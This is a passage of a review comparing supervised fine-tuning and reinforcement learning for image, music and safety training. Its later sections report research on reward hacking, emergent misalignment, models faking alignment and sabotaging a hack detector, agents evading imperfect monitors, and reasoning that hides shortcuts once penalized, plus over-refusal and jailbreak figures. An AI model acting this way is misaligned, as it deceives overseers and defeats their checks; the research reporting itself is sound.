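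Sun and colleagues did not compare CRAFT with PPO, GRPO or any other policy-gradient method. The only online method they compared it with was SPO, which creates preference pairs during denoising, and they acknowledge that online RL might perform better. CRAFT also did not target counting. It made SDXL's images look better and raised the model's overall GenEval score from 55.1% to 58.0%, but counting accuracy fell from 42.8% to 36.9%.

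### Negative advantages in CRAFT's theorem

Sun and colleagues present a theorem that CRAFT's objective is a lower bound on the objective of group-based RL methods such as GRPO. It resembles the earlier lower bound for filtered fine-tuning, but that derivation required nonnegative rewards. Advantages within a group average zero, so some must be negative unless all are zero.

The theorem also needs a substitute for the log-probability of an image. It uses a standard result for diffusion models:

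log p(image) ≥ −(weighted error in predicting the noise) + constant

A negative advantage reverses this inequality too, and the proof does not treat that case separately. It replaces the inequality with an equality, then assumes a very small update and drops the smaller terms. This supports an approximation near the starting model, but not a guaranteed lower bound. The theorem also assumes that the model generated the images from the prompt used in the loss, but CRAFT uses images generated from rewritten prompts.

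This problem may matter little in practice, because the 100 highest-scoring images probably have mostly positive advantages. If so, CRAFT is close to reward-weighted regression on a strictly filtered dataset. The filter may explain why CRAFT worked even though reward-weighted regression on whole groups did not improve the model in the *Flow-GRPO* comparison.

### Reward hacking in image models

In image generation, as in text, raising a reward model's score can make the output worse. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates images token by token, with different rewards. HPS, which predicts human preference, encouraged vivid, oversaturated images and made them match their prompts less well. Grounding DINO, an object detector, encouraged simple scenes with easily recognizable objects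 but lowered aesthetic scores. Combining the two rewards reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

One flaw appeared with every reward. The models drew duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. To see why training did not discourage such errors, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one clean and one visibly flawed. These are the results for six scorers:

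| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did about as well as chance, and the Aesthetic Score gave the flawed image the higher score more often than the clean one. The object detector usually gave both the same score, since a chair with a bent leg is still recognizable as a chair. CRAFT's filter used the Aesthetic Score and a version of HPS, so fine-tuning on the selected images could also teach a model flaws that these scorers don't detect.

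Hong and colleagues created the last scorer, ArtifactReward, as a remedy. It asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic flaws and uses the probability of the answer "no" as the reward. They developed the question's wording automatically, using about 200 labeled images. Its accuracy in the table may be somewhat inflated because it was tested on a small collection of the same kind of images.

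Adding ArtifactReward made the images more realistic in all the RL runs, according to GPT-4o's ratings on the WISE benchmark. For the 7B model trained with HPS, the realism score was 0.547 before RL, 0.475 after ordinary RL and 0.661 with ArtifactReward. The aesthetic score fell from 0.653 to 0.582 with ArtifactReward, probably because the colors became less vivid.

Reward hacking did not always make the model worse overall, since an image can improve in most respects and still contain an extra limb. For the 1B model, every reward raised GPT-4o's realism score from 0.355 to between 0.41 and 0.48, even without ArtifactReward.

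Optimizing one reward can lower others even without policy-gradient RL. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image model by following the reward's gradient directly. When they optimized only CLIP, a measure of how well an image matches its text, the CLIP score rose by 7.3% in 400 steps while two predictors of human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. Average scores can hide such trade-offs. Even with a method they designed to balance several rewards, only 17.1% of images beat the original model's on all four measures.

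### Separate rewards for music

Music also has several targets that can conflict. A song can follow its prompt and still be dull, or have a good melody and unintelligible words. Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024), in *MusicRL*, gave an early demonstration of RL with human feedback in this field. They trained Google's MusicLM, which generates audio token by token, with a simple policy-gradient method and a KL penalty. They used three rewards:

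- Text adherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the music.
- Sound quality is a prediction of how listeners would rate the recording from 1 to 5, regardless of the composition.
- User preference comes from a reward model trained on 300,000 choices between pairs of clips by users of a public demonstration.

Experienced listeners then compared the trained models with the original MusicLM:

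| Rewards in RL | Win rate against MusicLM |
|---|---|
| Text adherence and sound quality | 83% |
| User preference | 74% |
| Text adherence and sound quality, then user preference | 87% |

The win rates leave out ties. For the first model, listeners recorded 65% wins, 22% ties and 13% losses, so its win rate would be 76% if each tie counted as half a win. The study had no SFT arm, so it shows that RL improved MusicLM but not that RL improved it more than fine-tuning on good music would have.

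Separate rewards gave some control over what improved. Rewarding only sound quality raised the predicted quality rating from 3.5 to 4.6 but text adherence only from 0.58 to 0.61. Rewarding only text adherence raised text adherence to 0.71 and the quality rating to 4.1. With both rewards, the model reached a text adherence of 0.71 and a quality rating of 4.4.

User preference was harder to learn. The reward model predicted users' choices only 60% of the time. The researchers did no better when they judged 156 pairs themselves, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from differences in taste. Users chose the clip with the higher text-adherence score only 51.6% of the time, so a reward based on their choices gives little control over whether the music follows the prompt.

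The order of training mattered because the model began to over-optimize user preference in under 2,000 steps, which could sharply reduce text adherence, while the other two rewards took about 10,000 steps to optimize. Cideron and colleagues therefore trained on user preference last, for only 1,000 steps. This worked better than training on all three rewards together.

Music systems from 2026 still separate these goals, but rely more on DPO. Alibaba's WanSong generates songs of up to five minutes, with vocals and accompaniment on separate tracks. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes separate reward models for musicality, lyric accuracy and prompt alignment, each trained on human comparisons of that quality. After SFT, the developers apply DPO and then ReFL, which updates the generator directly along the gradient of the reward. The report calls this stage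 reinforcement learning, but neither method uses the policy gradient of PPO or GRPO.

DPO and ReFL affect different aspects of a song. DPO trains the model at every noise level, which helps with overall structure, but a preference between two whole songs is a noisy signal. ReFL trains it only near the end of denoising, so it mainly improves fine detail. Chen and colleagues also consider ReFL more prone to reward hacking, which is one reason to combine it with DPO.

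The finished system pronounced lyrics more accurately than its competitors, with an error rate of 7.4%, compared with 9.9% for Suno V5.5. It also scored 5.49 out of 10 for musicality, compared with 4.31 for Suno V5.5, but this lead is less convincing because Alibaba trained the scorer itself and the two systems were much closer on outside benchmarks. The report compares finished products and does not show how much DPO and ReFL contributed.

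StepFun's music model also went through SFT before DPO. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) based the DPO stage on expert judgments of musical quality and how well the music followed instructions. On a preliminary public leaderboard for songs with vocals, the finished model ranked behind only Suno V5.5 and Mureka.

StepAudio 3 can also write a plan before generating the sound, with the key, chords, rhythm and melody in a text form of sheet music. How closely the finished audio follows this plan could be a more checkable reward than general musical quality. Feng and colleagues note that following individual notes and chords differs from matching a text description, and their evaluation measures only the match to the description.

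## What each method does to refusals and honesty

A model can wrongly help with a harmful request or wrongly refuse a harmless one. Training that reduces one failure often increases the other, so a test of only harmful requests cannot show whether the model has learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. SFT teaches refusals through example answers, often written by another model. RL rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and, in some designs, for answering harmless ones well.

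### The same prompts for both methods

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared the two methods on models that write out long reasoning, which are often less safe than ordinary chat models. On AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.35 in the deception category, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size, scored 0.91. Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, scored 0.71 with it and 0.90 without. SFT on long mathematical reasoning similarly made Ren and colleagues' models comply with more harmful requests.

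The SFT runs used three public safety datasets with reasoned answers: STAR-1 (about 1,000 examples), SafeChain and R2D-R1. The RL runs used STAR-1's prompts without its answers. A Skywork reward model scored each response, including the reasoning. The RL algorithm was a variant of REINFORCE with clipping and a KL penalty. In the results below, the AIR-Bench score is the share of risky requests that the model refused, and "reasoning" is the average accuracy on GPQA Diamond, MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

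| Training | DeepSeek 7B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 54.5% | 0.73 | 0.40 | 67.7% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 50.6% | 0.75 | 0.43 | 59.9% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 52.7% | 0.49 | 0.29 | 64.7% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 54.5% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 68.1% |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 55.9% | 0.81 | 0.58 | 68.5% |

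The choice of SFT data mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL. SafeChain left the DeepSeek model no safer and made Qwen3-8B much less safe, which Jia and colleagues attribute to noisier examples. R2D-R1 improved safety but lowered reasoning accuracy by 4 points on one model and 8 on the other. STAR-1 improved safety on both models without lowering average reasoning accuracy, although the DeepSeek model lost 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond.

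RL's lead over SFT on STAR-1 was small on AttaQ and in reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B did slightly worse after RL than after SFT. The clearest difference was on AIR-Bench, where RL led by 7 points with both models. But a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench, and the paper doesn't measure needless refusals. Some of RL's lead may therefore come from refusing more often in general.

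Both methods used the same prompts, so this is a direct comparison. However, SFT learned from complete answers by DeepSeek-R1, while RL learned from a reward model trained on a large collection of preferences.

The effect of SFT on STAR-1 also depended on the model. It raised the average AttaQ score by 0.39 for the DeepSeek model but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview. Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1 suits the DeepSeek model because DeepSeek-R1 wrote both its answers and that model's earlier training data. In support, they found that the DeepSeek model assigned higher probabilities to the least likely tokens in those answers than Granite did. Granite also started from a higher score, which left less room to improve, but it still finished below the DeepSeek model. RL raised Granite's score by more than 0.05.

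Jia and colleagues measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" to see how training changed the reasoning. On harmful prompts, entropy fell from 0.24 to 0.12 after SFT and to 0.09 after RL. On AIME 2024 problems, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT but only to 3.00 after RL. They take the larger drop after SFT on these problems as a sign that SFT restricts exploration and so harms reasoning. But the SFT model scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 than the original, 46.9% against 46.3%, which doesn't support the claim that SFT harms reasoning.

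### Rewarding refusals and useful answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, designed a reward that addresses needless refusals directly. Each training prompt needs only a label, harmful or harmless. The model first writes its reasoning about whether the request is safe, then an answer. A program checks the format and looks for stock refusal phrases in the answer. The rewards are:

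Harmful prompt: format reward + a if the answer is a refusal

Harmless prompt: format reward − a if the answer is a refusal, or + max(z, 0) if it is not

Here a is a fixed amount, and z is the advantage GRPO would calculate from a reward model's helpfulness ratings of the answers in the group. If four answers to a harmless question get ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the values of z are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the helpfulness rewards are 0, 0, 0.45 and 1.34. Replacing the negative values with 0 keeps a poor answer from scoring below a refusal in the same format. Without this step, the model could learn to refuse harmless questions that it answers badly.

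They trained three instruction-tuned models with PPO. The alternatives to PPO are Direct Refusal, which teaches a model to give standard refusals; SCoT, which teaches it to imitate written safety reasoning; and Circuit Breaker, which changes its internal representations to interrupt harmful outputs. The table gives the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) on WildGuardTest, and the share of harmless requests that the model answered on CoCoNot, where these requests resemble ones a model should refuse.

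| Model and measure | Original | Direct Refusal | Circuit Breaker | SCoT | AlphaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, jailbreaks | 31.6% | 18.5% | 14.0% | 9.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmless answered | 88.9% | 86.5% | 87.3% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | 14.0% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmless answered | 88.9% | 84.4% | 93.1% | 76.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreaks | 27.1% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
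| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless answered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% | 93.1% |

AlphaAlign resisted jailbreaks best on all three models and refused fewer harmless requests than either form of imitation. Needless refusals fell from about 11% to 9% for the two smaller models, but rose from 3.7% to 6.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, so RL did not remove the trade-off for that model. Circuit Breaker refused fewer harmless requests than AlphaAlign on two of the models.

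The effect on other abilities was also mixed. All three models improved on AlpacaEval, and the two Qwen models gained 3 to 4 points on the GSM8K mathematics problems, but Llama lost 8.3 points on GSM8K and 2.1 on MMLU. The safety evaluation first looked for refusal phrases, and then a separate safety model judged the answers. The first step resembles the check that supplied the reward, so the safety results may favor AlphaAlign slightly.

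Zhang and colleagues also trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with the safety reward alone. It became safer than the developer's instruction-tuned version, and it made fewer needless refusals as training continued. They infer that the model had already learned much of what it needed to recognize harmful requests during pretraining. This would explain why fewer than 200 steps of RL were enough without any examples of safe reasoning.

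### Teaching the policy first, then rewarding its use

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) combined the two methods for its o-series reasoning models. Earlier safety training used written rules to label or rank answers, and the model had to infer the rules from the results. Deliberative alignment teaches the text of the rules:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data.
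2. A reasoning model receives safety-related prompts together with the relevant rules, and writes a chain of thought and an answer. A reward model that also has the rules filters the results.
3. SFT trains on these results with the rules removed from the prompt, so the model has to learn what they contain.
4. RL then uses the same reward model to score new answers.

The resulting model, o1, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The models differ in much more than safety training, so this comparison does not isolate the method's effect. Guan and colleagues, who developed the method, ran a more informative test by including safety data in only the SFT stage, only the RL stage, both or neither. Including it in just one stage gave results between those for neither and both. They suggest that SFT gives the model a strong tendency towards safe reasoning and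 that RL teaches it to use that reasoning more effectively.

For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI kept the two stages but trained the model to give the most helpful safe answer instead of choosing between refusing and fully complying. The RL reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an unsafe answer gets a low reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets a lower reward than a safe answer that helps with part of the request. OpenAI found that safety improved most on requests that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

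*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) stops using a fixed list of rules as a filter and instead applies RL to reasoning that the model generates about varied cases. This improved safety on several benchmarks and reduced needless refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested 7 teacher and 6 student models and found that a safety gap remained after training, which it traces to unsafe behavior in the base model.

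Google has some evidence that SFT can produce most of a model's safety behavior. Its researchers applied the company's SFT data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. On safety tests, these models behaved much like the finished products, which surprised the researchers. The experiment compares SFT alone with Google's full training and has no RL-only version. It suggests that RL changed little on those tests, though RL with a different reward might change more.

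### Harmful examples that spread

SFT can also make a model misaligned on subjects far from its training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On eight selected questions about other subjects, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was 6%.

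Two controls help explain the result. A model trained on secure code stayed aligned, and so did a model trained on the same kind of flawed code in examples where the user asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment. In the original examples, the assistant was deceiving its user, and the model seems to have learned that deceptive character along with the code.

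Refusal tests can miss this problem. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, unlike models trained to comply with them. In another version, the flawed code appeared only when the prompt contained a certain phrase, and the model gave misaligned answers to other questions only when they included that phrase.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in 2025 with other kinds of bad examples, such as incorrect health advice. They also found an internal feature, associated with text by morally questionable characters, that became more active in the misaligned models. Further SFT on a few hundred good examples largely restored alignment.

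The same researchers also produced broad misalignment with RL by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers, so either method can cause it. None of these experiments compares harmful SFT examples with an equally harmful reward, so we can't tell which method is more likely to cause it.

### Exploits that spread

In those RL runs, the researchers deliberately rewarded bad answers. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers showed that a model can also become misaligned when the developer wants good answers but the reward has a flaw. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through additional training documents or its prompt. They then ran RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks whose tests a model could pass without solving the problem.

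At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, its misalignment rose on all six of the researchers' evaluations, none of which had been part of the training. In a comparison run on the same tasks, the researchers discouraged cheating, and misalignment did not rise in the same way. The likely cause is therefore the cheating rather than RL on programming in general.

Some of the new behavior was dishonest. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

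Standard RLHF only partly fixed the model's misalignment. The model behaved well in conversations like those in its safety training but remained misaligned on agent tasks, where it acts through tools. A developer who tested it only in conversations could have concluded that the misalignment was gone.

Three remedies worked:

- Preventing the cheating, for example by penalizing it or fixing the tasks, also prevented the wider misalignment.
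- Safety training on a broader range of situations reduced the misalignment that remained on agent tasks.
- Telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

Inoculation prompting works much like Betley and colleagues' control with the security class. In both cases, the model learns the same outputs, but the prompt makes them legitimate, so they no longer imply that the assistant is deceptive. A developer would still have to remove the cheating itself.

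The experiment shows that RL can fail in this way, but not how often it does in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it. The experiment also had no SFT group for comparison.

### Why a penalty may not be enough

The obvious remedy for cheating is to penalize it, but a penalty works only when a monitor notices the violation. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays whenever

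reward from breaking the rule − chance of detection × penalty > reward from obeying it

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 2 when a monitor catches it breaking a rule. It succeeds 90% of the time if it breaks the rule and 60% if it obeys. If the monitor catches 20% of violations, the average reward is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for breaking the rule and 0.6 for obeying. If the agent learns to halve its chance of detection, the average reward for breaking the rule rises to 0.7, and RL will favor breaking it. More training can therefore make a model less safe even when the rules and the monitor stay the same.

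A larger penalty or a better monitor would move the threshold, but Baum argues that neither removes the incentive to avoid detection. Separate safety training may not remove it either, if the agent can distinguish that training from its ordinary tasks and obeys the rules only during safety training. The partial success of RLHF in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with this concern. But Baum's argument is theoretical and is about what the reward favors, which a particular model may not learn.

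### When the reward reaches the reasoning

The chain of thought is one of the best places to look for cheating, because models often write about a shortcut there before taking it. If RL penalizes this, the model can learn either to stop taking shortcuts or to take them without writing about them.

Google saw the second outcome after a mistake in its own training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, describes a small run in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. In the passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes from the report, these were the changes during training:

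| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about reward hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks not mentioned in the reasoning | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Judging by the reasoning alone, hacking fell by more than half, but the solutions suggest that it increased. If we take the 26% as an estimate of the rise in hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in vocabulary would then come from the model saying less about its hacks, rather than from hacking less.

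In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Both runs used RL, so comparing them gives no evidence about whether SFT would produce more honest reports. OpenAI researchers had found the same effect in 2025 when they deliberately penalized a programming agent for reasoning about cheating. The agent kept cheating but learned to leave its intention out of its reasoning.

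Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the Google run as an example of why the company does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. AlphaAlign's reward similarly depends only on the final answer, apart from the required format. In *Beyond SFT*, however, RL also rewarded the models for how their reasoning read, so safer-looking reasoning from them is weaker evidence of safety than their final answers.
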